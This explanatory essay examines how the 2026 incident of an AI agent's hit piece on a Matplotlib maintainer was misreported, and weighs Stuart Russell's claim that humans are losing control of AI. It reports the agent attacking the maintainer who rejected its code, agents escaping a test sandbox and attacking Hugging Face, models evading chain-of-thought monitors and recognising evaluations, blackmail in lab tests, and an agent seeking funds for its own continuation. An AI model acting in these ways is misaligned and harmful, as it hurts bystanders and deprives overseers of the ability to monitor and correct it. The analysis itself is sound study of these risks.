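TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) contains two errors of its own. It says that Ars took the article down two days after publishing it, which makes Ars look slower to act than it was. Ars removed the article the same afternoon and published the editor's note two days later. TheWrap also misquoted Edwards, who had written that he took accuracy in his work "very seriously". It left out those two words, and the resulting sentence barely makes sense. Edwards had posted his statement as images, so somebody probably dropped the words while retyping it. Human error can therefore also produce a false quotation, although this one is much less harmful than sentences the speaker never wrote.

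### Reworded quotations and a wrong number

Some websites that summarize technology news, apparently relying heavily on AI to write their items, made worse mistakes. They are poor sources on the incident, but they show what happens to a story when software rewrites it.

One example is *AI Agent Publishes Hit Piece on matplotlib Maintainer After PR Rejection*, on a site that collects news about AI tools. It gives Matplotlib's downloads as about 1.3 billion a month, ten times the figure in Shambaugh's first post. It also puts quotation marks around sentences that neither Shambaugh nor the agent wrote in that form.

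| Published by | Supposed speaker | Words inside quotation marks | Original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Shambaugh | "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace" | None |
| AI tools site | Shambaugh | "a surge in low-quality contributions generated by coding agents" | "a surge in low quality contributions enabled by coding agents" |
| AI tools site | Shambaugh | "forced us to implement policies requiring human involvement" | "we have implemented a policy requiring a human in the loop" |
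| AI tools site | The agent | "He was protecting his turf." | "He tried to protect his little fiefdom." |
| TheWrap | Edwards | "I take accuracy in my work and this is a painful failure" | The same, with "very seriously" after "work" |

Translation could explain both the number and the wording. Chinese and Japanese have a single word for a hundred million, so a writer in either language would give 130 million as 1.3 of that unit, which a careless translator could turn into 1.3 billion. Sentences translated into another language and back also tend to keep their meaning but lose their wording, as these did. This is a guess, since the site doesn't explain how it produced the item.

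The reworded quotations are distorted, while the one in Ars is invented. A reader of the tools site still gets a fair idea of what Shambaugh thought about poor contributions. But the same item claims that unnamed "researchers" consider this the first observed case of coercive behaviour by an AI agent. Shambaugh had said something similar about his own case, though more cautiously. Attributing the claim to researchers makes it sound like an independent finding.

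Software sometimes gets the story right. The summary in OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) is labeled "AI generated", so readers know to check it, and its short account of the affair matches what Harrison Dupré reported.

### Distortions that change what the case shows

Unlike the tenfold overstatement of downloads, a mistake about timing can affect arguments about the agent. AI Insight Log reported in *When No One Orders It* that the hit piece appeared 59 hours after Shambaugh rejected the code. The real gap was about half an hour, and 59 hours was the length of the agent's unbroken run of activity on GitHub. A delay of two and a half days would have given an operator plenty of time to plan an attack, so the error weakens the case for the claim in the article's title, that no one instructed the agent.

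Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, correctly reports the agent's apology but adds that the hit piece was "subsequently removed or renamed". Shambaugh contradicts this in his fourth post, written more than a week after the attack, where he notes that the piece had not come down after the apology. The mistake may come from the faulty link that the agent first posted under its pull request. Anyone who followed a copy of that link would have reached an error page and could easily have concluded that the post was gone. The corrected address, which Rathbun also gives at the end of the work log, led to the post. The error is unfair to Shambaugh because it suggests that the agent undid the damage when it had only apologized for it.

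The next two errors concern the part a human played, and in each the writer stated as fact something the evidence leaves open. In the New York Times, Spiers wrote that the agent "introduced its own instruction for itself", the line "Don't stand down". The operator claimed not to know where that line came from. daily.dev's *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?*, a summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, also states that the agent added the line itself. Readers of either piece would think it established that the agent had made itself more aggressive, which is far more alarming than an operator writing a rude configuration file.

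The word "blackmailed" in the daily.dev title is also wrong. Shambaugh discussed blackmail at length, but as something future agents might do. The summary beneath the title correctly describes "a personal attack".

In a post the week after the attack, Techdirt described the agent as "likely prompted by its operator" and suggested that the operator resented Shambaugh for questioning whether AI-generated code belonged in open source. Nobody had any evidence about the operator's feelings, and Shambaugh hadn't raised that question. The word "likely" makes the first claim easier to defend, but Shambaugh later estimated only a one-in-five chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack.

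Apart from the line about SOUL.md, Spiers's column is fairly accurate. Her quotations from the agent's post and from Shambaugh's blog match the originals. She gives his worst case as one person with a thousand bots. The number in his second post is a hundred, but she also interviewed him, and he may have used the larger number then. She describes Matplotlib as a place to find "reusable code for common problems," a description that would fit almost any software library and omits that Matplotlib draws charts.

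The column picked up further errors when the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times reprinted it on 25 February. In the digital copy of Spiers's *The rise of the bratty machines* (2026), a picture caption names the victim as "Scott Shambae", although the text beside it spells his name correctly. Whoever digitized the page may have introduced the misspelling. The caption also calls the attacker "autonomous agent OpenClaw", but OpenClaw is software that a great many people use to run agents, not the agent that wrote the post.

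### Details that went out of date

Some statements became wrong only because new evidence appeared. 404 Media reported that nobody could tell whether MJ Rathbun was an agent or a person, which was a fair judgement of the public evidence at the time. Within days, Shambaugh published the activity record, which made a human impostor very unlikely. Repeating 404 Media's judgement in March would therefore have misinformed readers, even with an accurate citation.

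Parts of Shambaugh's posts are also out of date. His second post still contains the guess about his blog blocking AI tools, with a short update about the statement from Ars but no mention of Edwards's explanation. His third still reports that nobody has come forward to claim the agent. He added links to the later posts at the top of each one, which helps people who read the series but not a person or program that uses only a single page.

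### Whether the correction worked

In his second post, Shambaugh treated the Ars article as an early example of what he feared, an AI tool adding falsehoods about him to the permanent record through a major news outlet. But a few days later, after the editor's note, he called the affair "an example of these systems working". Ars had a reputation to protect, so it admitted the error and apologized. More than 1,300 people commented on its statement, and they knew who to be angry with. He contrasted Ars with the agent, which had no reputation to lose and no known owner.

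The outcome supports him on this. Ars's false quotations were online for less than two hours. A named reporter took the blame within two days and had lost his job by the end of the month. The agent's attack stayed up, and its operator, who is still anonymous, kept the agent running for six more days. Ember, the OpenClaw agent that commented on Shambaugh's posts, claimed that neither set of falsehoods was "traceable to a responsible human", which was soon untrue of the quotations in Ars.

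But the correction also depended on luck. Shambaugh read the article the day it appeared, had a blog that thousands were following that week, and could point to a public text that didn't contain the quoted sentences. Someone misquoted from a telephone interview would have had a harder time proving it. The summary-site item with the wrong download figure names no author for readers to complain to, and such small errors rarely draw as many as 1,300 comments.

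Copies of the retracted article also survive, and Aftermath and Shambaugh both linked to an archived version. Shambaugh also asked Ars to restore the full text with the reason for the retraction marked on it. He evidently thought a labelled false quotation was less harmful than a missing article. This seems right, because the invented sentences do little harm in a report that identifies them as invented, whereas an unexplained gap leaves readers to guess.

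Shambaugh worried that people would take "did not meet our standards" to mean that Ars had withdrawn the story because the agent's attack never happened, and wrote that some already had. The retraction did not imply this, since the pull request and the agent's posts were public and did not depend on Ars, but a reader could easily have made the mistake. 404 Media's report on the retraction also questioned whether MJ Rathbun was really an agent. Fisher's note made clear that the problem was the quotations, but in the passages that 404 Media and Aftermath reproduce, Fisher never says that the attack was real. Shambaugh was still asking for a more specific explanation the day after the note appeared.

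## Stuart Russell's claim that we are losing control

Stuart Russell drew a much larger conclusion from the hit piece than most reporters did. On 18 February, a week after it appeared, he told an audience in New Delhi about the attack on Shambaugh and said, "We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control." Russell is a British-born professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He has studied AI for over 40 years, published one of the field's most authoritative textbooks in 1995 and founded a research centre on AI safety in 2016, according to *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026). This experience gives weight to his general views on AI, but nothing suggests that he had inside knowledge of the Matplotlib case.

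### The talk in New Delhi

New Delhi had two AI summits with similar names that week. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside India’s AI Impact Summit* that the Indian government's AI Impact Summit lasted five days and drew more than 20 heads of state. The broadcaster NDTV held its India.AI Summit on the Wednesday, at the ITC Maurya hotel. Russell went to both, and talked about Shambaugh at NDTV's, in a session that NDTV lists as "Who Decides? The Question at the Heart of AI".

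NDTV's *We Are Losing Control* quotes Russell describing "a gentleman who runs a Python repository" who had rejected code from an AI system. Russell said the system then wrote a post "smearing this gentleman" in revenge, and that "this was not something that any human being told him to do" ("him" presumably meaning the AI). He also said that AI systems email him, claiming to be conscious and demanding rights, and he called this "spontaneous behaviour" too. He said it didn't really surprise him, because "these are not systems that we designed" and their creators don't understand them.

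This summary of the case is roughly right, though Shambaugh is one of several maintainers. Russell said that such projects vet code for quality but didn't mention that Shambaugh had closed the request for a different reason, so his listeners may have assumed that the code was bad. More importantly, Russell stated as fact that no human ordered the attack, while Shambaugh had written that this was "more than likely" the case. The operator's statement supports Russell, but it had probably come out a day or less before he spoke, and he may not have seen it.

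Another NDTV story on the same session, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, gives Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, as the evidence that we are losing control. Russell said that agents there were inventing their own religion, complaining that humans were watching them and proposing to talk in a language that humans couldn't understand. He counted this among the "very significant and disturbing developments" of the previous week or two. Moltbook is weaker evidence than the Matplotlib case, because people could prompt their agents to post such things, and Li's study suggests that many did.

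NDTV (2026) also posted a video clip of Russell on its live page, but no full transcript of the session seems to be public. The written reports give only excerpts, so it is hard to tell how closely he tied his conclusion to any one example.

### How the wording changed in the retelling

Russell qualifies his claim twice. "Seem" marks it as an impression, and "in the process" means that humans still have some control to lose. NDTV's headline drops both qualifications but puts the shortened version in quotation marks. Hindustan Hindi News' *Humans Are Losing Control* (2026), an automatic copy dated 18 February, probably preserves an earlier NDTV headline with different wording. Readers of either headline would think they were reading Russell's exact words.

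The change is larger in Kerala Kaumudi's *Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer* (2026), which appeared the following day. Russell had said that one AI system wrote one post "in revenge", but the headline describes ongoing revenge by artificial intelligence as a whole. The article also rearranges Russell's sentences inside quotation marks, though without changing their meaning much.

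| Russell's words, or NDTV's report of them | Later wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control" | "We Are Losing Control" (NDTV headline) | An impression becomes a flat statement |
| The same sentence | "Humans Are Losing Control" (Hindustan Hindi News headline) | The same, with a new subject |
| An AI system wrote terrible things about a man "in revenge" | "Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge" (Kerala Kaumudi headline) | One past act becomes a continuing act by AI in general |
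| Humanity has no answer to how it would "retain control" | Humanity has no answer to how to "regain control" (Kerala Kaumudi) | A warning about the future becomes a report that control has gone |

The last change, from "retain" to "regain", matters most for Russell's argument because it implies that people have already lost control, which he did not say. It may be only a slip in translation or rewriting, since the article has others. It calls Shambaugh a "volunteer trainer" and says that the agent had been active since November 2025, which is when the software that became OpenClaw came out. But Kerala Kaumudi also added a fact that Russell left out, which is that Shambaugh's decision had nothing to do with the quality of the code.

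NDTV wrongly reported that the account removed the hit piece after a backlash, and repeated this in a summary labelled as AI-written at the top of the page. Shambaugh found that the post stayed up after the apology. The error makes the incident seem like weaker evidence for Russell's conclusion, since an agent that withdraws an attack when people object looks easier to control than one that leaves it online.

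Madhyamam, another Indian outlet, based its article on NDTV's Chernobyl story or something very like it. *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation* doesn't mention Shambaugh, so the AI forum is its only evidence for the claim that we are losing control. It also credits Russell with calling Chernobyl a cautionary tale about secrecy and weak governance, but in NDTV's story that sentence was the reporter's own background. Russell had mentioned Chernobyl because an AI company's chief executive had told him privately that a disaster on that scale would be the best case, as it would make governments regulate.

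### What Russell wanted from governments

Russell had come to India to argue for regulation. At the government's summit on 17 February, he told the news agency AFP that political leaders were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty". In his view, the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing one another, but investors would fire any who stopped alone, so only governments acting together could end the race. NDTV carried the interview as *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026). AFP's report does not mention the Matplotlib case, and Russell's argument there does not depend on it.

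The summit didn't produce the restraint he wanted. As Nolan reports, 88 countries and international organizations endorsed a declaration on inclusive AI development, and the companies made voluntary commitments. The meeting also brought announcements of more than $200 billion in investment.

At NDTV's event, Russell asked governments to decide how much risk they would accept for each kind of harm. In a column for The New World, Koch reports Russell's view that a developer should have to prove, before releasing a product, that the chance of losing control is below a fixed limit. Russell compares this to nuclear power, where people accept a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. In October he called for compulsory state certification of AI models, like that for passenger aircraft, and criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow down.

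Such a test might not have stopped MJ Rathbun. The operator kept switching between models that were already available and added a personality file, a blog and a GitHub account. A regulator could have examined each model by itself and found it safe without learning what it would do in that setup. Certification would also have to cover the software that turns a model into an agent, in this case OpenClaw, which anyone is free to copy and change.

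### Russell's argument as a set of premises

Russell was speaking from a stage, not writing a proof, but the reported remarks add up to an argument with five premises:

1. An AI agent attacked Shambaugh without anyone telling it to.
2. AI systems email Russell, without anyone asking them to, claiming to be conscious and demanding rights.
3. The people who make these systems do not understand them.
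4. The major AI companies aim to build machines more intelligent than humans.
5. Nobody has explained how humans would keep control of such machines, a problem Russell traces to a lecture by Alan Turing in 1951.

Russell concludes from these that humans seem to be losing control today. Only the attack and the emails are about what AI systems are already doing, so his claim about today depends mostly on them and on Moltbook. The companies' aims and Turing's problem concern machines that did not yet exist when Russell spoke. Someone could reject everything he said about Shambaugh and still share his fears about the future.

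### An attack that nobody ordered

The operator denied ordering the hit piece, which supports Russell's claim that nobody told the agent to attack, and Shambaugh later put the chance of an uninstructed attack at 75%. But "spontaneous" is misleading, because the operator's account also shows that a person had set the agent up and told it to answer comments by itself, which Russell's version left out.

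Russell's theory of how AI goes wrong gives him a good reply. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an interview he gave in October, explains what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a person sets a goal and the machine works out actions that will achieve it. This is fairly safe for a robot that can only roll around a laboratory, because people can foresee most of what it might do when told to go to the lift. It becomes dangerous when the machine has many possible actions in the real world. Russell compares this danger to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food, drink and family.

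On this view, people lose control by giving a capable machine a goal and failing to foresee how it will pursue it, so the fact that a human set up the agent does not count against Russell's claim. The operator wanted the agent to fix scientific software, but it attacked a volunteer.

The comparison with Midas only partly fits. Midas got exactly what he asked for, whereas MJ Rathbun followed some of its instructions and ignored others. The agent broke a rule in its file against being "an asshole", and the hit piece did nothing to get the code accepted. This is still a problem of control, but a more ordinary one than an agent following its instructions too literally.

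### Emails from machines

The emails Russell received are harder to assess because they aren't public. A person can ask a chatbot to write to a famous professor about its own consciousness, or send such a message under the chatbot's name, and the recipient can't tell the difference. Someone who has had long conversations with a chatbot about its inner life might do this sincerely. Without knowing who set up the senders, Russell had little basis for calling the emails spontaneous.

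A similar case from later that month is better documented. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* describes a message to Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, about his paper on AI and consciousness. The sender introduced itself as a Claude model running as an autonomous agent and said Shevlin's work addressed "questions I actually face". Nearly a month later, Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford, said publicly that he had built the agent.

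Yue had written the agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it memory, web access and limited credit, and told it to decide for itself "what it wants to do" and "who it will become". It detected that its resources were running down, began reading philosophy papers, and then emailed Shevlin and two researchers at AI companies. By this account, nobody told it to write to anyone. But Yue's instructions and the shrinking budget had pointed it firmly towards questions about existence.

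The model's training also encourages it to talk about consciousness. A commentator quoted by Futurism argued that Claude "has in effect been told to adopt the persona" of an assistant unsure whether it is conscious, and could as easily have adopted a very different one. Shevlin gave a simpler explanation, that models talk about consciousness because they learn from the writing of people, who talk about it too. Neither he nor Yue took the email as evidence that the agent was conscious.

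More such messages followed. According to Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, an agent calling itself Isabella Cognita offered the researcher Cameron Berg its "first-person access" to the questions he studies, and another asked Toby Ord of Oxford to help pay for its continued existence. Shevlin heard from several more agents after he posted about the first one, so some of the messages were a response to publicity.

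Russell doesn't need the emails to be truthful. It would be enough for his argument if agents contacted strangers without being asked, as Yue's agent apparently did. That shows initiative, but it is weak evidence that people are losing control, because Yue had set the agent's budget and could end the experiment. The agent also couldn't read Shevlin's reply, perhaps because of an error. The claim to be conscious doesn't affect the argument either way. A machine without consciousness could be just as hard to stop, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik points out in The New York Times' *Study A.I. Consciousness?* that "there is no definitive test" for it.

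### Systems that their makers don't understand

Russell told NDTV's audience that people did not design these systems. He has also said that developers "grow" them, according to Koch, who compares the training to telling a dog that it has been good or bad. Taken literally, the claim that people did not design the systems is too strong, because engineers choose a model's structure, its training text and the behaviour they reward. But they don't write the rules by which the finished model picks its words. These rules arise from training, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code.

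But people control many things they don't understand. Riders controlled horses for thousands of years without knowing how a horse's brain works, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Control requires reliable ways to predict and correct behaviour, and people can learn these from experience.

People have had little experience with AI systems, and the systems keep changing. In February 2026 nobody had long experience of OpenClaw agents, least of all one whose underlying model kept changing. But developers do understand some of their systems' behavior. Anthropic, for example, formed a theory of why its models resorted to blackmail in tests, and changed its training until they stopped. Russell is right that developers can't fully explain their systems. That makes it harder for them to know in advance where control will fail, but it doesn't mean they can't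 control the systems.

### Smarter machines and Turing's problem

The companies openly say that they aim to exceed human intelligence. The dispute is over whether humans would lose control if the companies succeeded. In the remarks on NDTV's live page, Russell said that "intelligence is what gives us power over the world", and asked how humans could "maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves".

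The wording of the question almost decides the answer. If the machines are more powerful than people, then people by definition don't have power over them. Russell needs to show that more *intelligent* machines would also be more powerful. Among humans, more intelligent people often have less power, because power also depends on money, law, numbers and physical force. Cabinets overrule brilliant scientists, and a company's owner can dismiss cleverer employees.

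Russell would answer that differences among people are small compared with those between species. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he calls this the gorilla problem: gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans decide, because humans are more intelligent. An AI system could also make a thousand copies of itself, which a clever employee can't do. This is a serious reply, but the MJ Rathbun incident does not support it. The agent was not more intelligent than the maintainers, misread a short comment and did not get its code accepted.

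In his 1951 lecture, Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that humans should then expect them to take control. In a BBC talk the same year, he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a possible safeguard. Russell has long argued that an off switch may not be enough, because a machine pursuing a fixed goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

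Russell does not think the problem is insoluble. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. He told the Futurology podcast that if developers built safety in from the start, humans might "coexist indefinitely and even flourish" with such systems. He objects that companies are racing ahead before anyone has a proven solution. At NDTV's summit, Chris Lehane of OpenAI took what he called "a little bit more of an optimistic view", pointing to the safety mechanisms the company builds into models before release and to government AI safety institutes. These precautions are real, but they do not yet address machines that could work around them.

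### What counts as losing control

Later in 2026, Russell gave a fairly exact definition of losing control in a conversation on the podcast, which Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. Russell described a point at which an AI system is capable enough to achieve any objectives it has, even ones that conflict with what people want. He called this the "loss-of-control transition" because people would then have no further influence over events.

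He then described an earlier threshold that is much harder to notice. Humans cross it when less time remains before the loss-of-control transition than they need to solve the control problem. If the transition were ten years away and a solution would take fifteen, humans would still be in charge but on course to lose control. He said that most of the people he talks to think humans have already crossed this threshold.

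Gardels's headline again goes further than the quotations beneath it. Gardels writes that in Russell's view AI has now crossed the threshold that scientists feared, but Russell speaks of what happens "before that loss-of-control transition happens", which places the transition in the future. Only the earlier threshold may already have been crossed. Russell's February statement that we are "in the process" of losing control is consistent with this, since it places us between the threshold and the transition.

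The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published two weeks before Russell's talk, uses "loss of control" in a similarly strict sense, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, the systems of the time weren't capable of this but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help.

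The MJ Rathbun incident was nowhere near a loss of control by either definition. The agent could not achieve its aims against opposition, since one maintainer blocked its code change by closing the pull request. It was not outside everyone's control either, because its operator could send it messages, edit its files or turn it off. The account stopped posting after the operator came forward.

The agent apparently didn't resist the shutdown, and no report describes an attempt to avoid it. The agent published a description of its own configuration titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which suggests that it expected the shutdown. But the operator could also post to the blog, so the title is only weak evidence of what the agent had been told.

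### Who could have stopped the agent

Control can mean the power to direct a system, to correct it or to stop it, and different people had different amounts of each.

| Who | Could they direct the agent? | Could they correct it? | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Yes, with messages and the personality file | Yes, and told it to be "more professional" | Yes, but left it running for six days |
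| GitHub | No | It could have removed posts | It could have closed the account and the blog, but not the agent itself |
| Matplotlib's maintainers | No | Only by replying to it | They could ban it from their project |
| Shambaugh, as the person attacked | No | Only by replying to it | No, he could only ask others to |

"Neglected control" describes the operator's part better than "loss of control", because the operator had all three powers and hardly used them. A driver who takes both hands off the wheel has not lost control of the car in the same way as a driver whose brakes have failed, although either may hit a pedestrian.

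Russell said that "we" are losing control, and the best argument for that wording is that "we" means people in general, including bystanders like Shambaugh. He had no more power over this agent than he would have had over one that had actually escaped human control, and he didn't know who ran it or whether anyone was watching it. If millions of people run agents and few supervise them, society can lose much of its practical control over what AI does even though every agent can still be switched off.

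This worry is reasonable, but it differs from the one behind the definitions and needs different remedies. When operators neglect to control their agents, laws can hold them responsible, and software can require approval before an agent publishes anything. Neither would help against a system that nobody can stop. Russell used the Matplotlib case as a sign of this second danger, which made it sound as if someone had tried and failed to shut the agent down, when nobody had tried.

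Neglecting to supervise agents could still lead to a loss of control. People who get used to leaving agents alone may build businesses and public services that can't run without them, and then find that switching them off is too disruptive. MJ Rathbun was far from that stage and was shut down without disrupting anyone.

### One case and a trend

"Losing" describes a change over time. Showing it would require comparing how much control people had earlier with how much they have now. A single incident can't do that, but it can show that something is possible. Before February 2026, a sceptic could have said that no agent in ordinary use had ever researched and attacked a person who got in its way, but the MJ Rathbun incident is a counterexample if the operator is telling the truth.

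Agents of this kind were also new, so there had been little opportunity for an earlier case. The first accident with a new kind of vehicle tends to come soon after people start driving it, and is weak evidence that driving is getting more dangerous.

Incidents could rise even if each agent became less likely to attack someone. The expected number of attacks is the number of agents multiplied by the chance that each one attacks. If, to use invented figures, 200,000 agents each have a one in 100,000 chance of attacking someone in a given month, the expected number is two. If there are later two million agents and each is half as likely to attack, it is ten. The public would be worse off even though the agents behaved better. Russell's claim could be about the total number of attacks or the chance that each agent attacks. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that reported incidents of scheming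 rose almost fivefold in six months, but their count can't separate the two, and people may also have become keener to report such incidents.

Russell gave other examples, but they don't show that we are losing control either. Posts on an AI forum and emails about consciousness are different kinds of behaviour from an attack on a maintainer, and all of them came to his attention because they were striking. An expert who collects striking cases will find more of them in a year when many people are experimenting with agents, whether or not control is weakening.

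### Stronger evidence from later in 2026

Russell repeated his warning in June, according to the German news item *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). By then the Matplotlib case was four months old, and events in the following months gave him much better examples.

During the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment built for testing their hacking skills. According to Tom's Guide, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is closer to what Russell means than anything MJ Rathbun did, because a leading developer rather than an anonymous hobbyist was running the agents, and they got past a barrier it had built to contain them. InternetUA reports that in the autumn OpenAI held back a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns that its goals did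 not match human interests. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for about a week and a half after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The failed containment is evidence for Russell's claim, but people noticed, investigated and decided what to do next, and the models didn't prevent them. A company that can halt its most advanced work and later resume it has not lost control in the sense used in the International AI Safety Report. OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model also counts against Russell's view that executives can't stop because their investors would remove them, although a short delay is much easier to defend to investors than a long one.

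To keep intervening like this, people need to see what AI systems are doing, and the evidence on whether they can has moved in Russell's direction. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, published its findings on this kind of monitoring on 2 December. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening faster than they had expected.

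Unlike Russell's examples in February, this is evidence of a trend, because the institute looked for the same properties in successive models. The evidence is limited because some of the tests measured what a model can do more than what it would do unasked. These tests involved telling a model to escape from a deliberately weak simulated enclosure and seeing whether a monitor caught it. But the institute also refers to real incidents in which systems misbehaved, including one during its own testing.

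Models have also become better at recognizing tests. In a November lecture in Toronto, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that systems were already adjusting their behaviour to what they thought an evaluator wanted. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's further warning that a future system trying to resist human control could recruit human allies and create confusion about what was happening, leaving people unable to tell whether an AI, a company or a government was to blame.

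That last part is a forecast, but the Matplotlib case already fits it in a small way. For most of a week, nobody outside could say whether an agent or a person was behind the attack. The operator knew it was an agent and could still turn it off. Such confusion would matter far more if a system's own developers were unsure what it was doing, and the institute's findings suggest that this will become harder for them to judge unless they find better ways to monitor their models.
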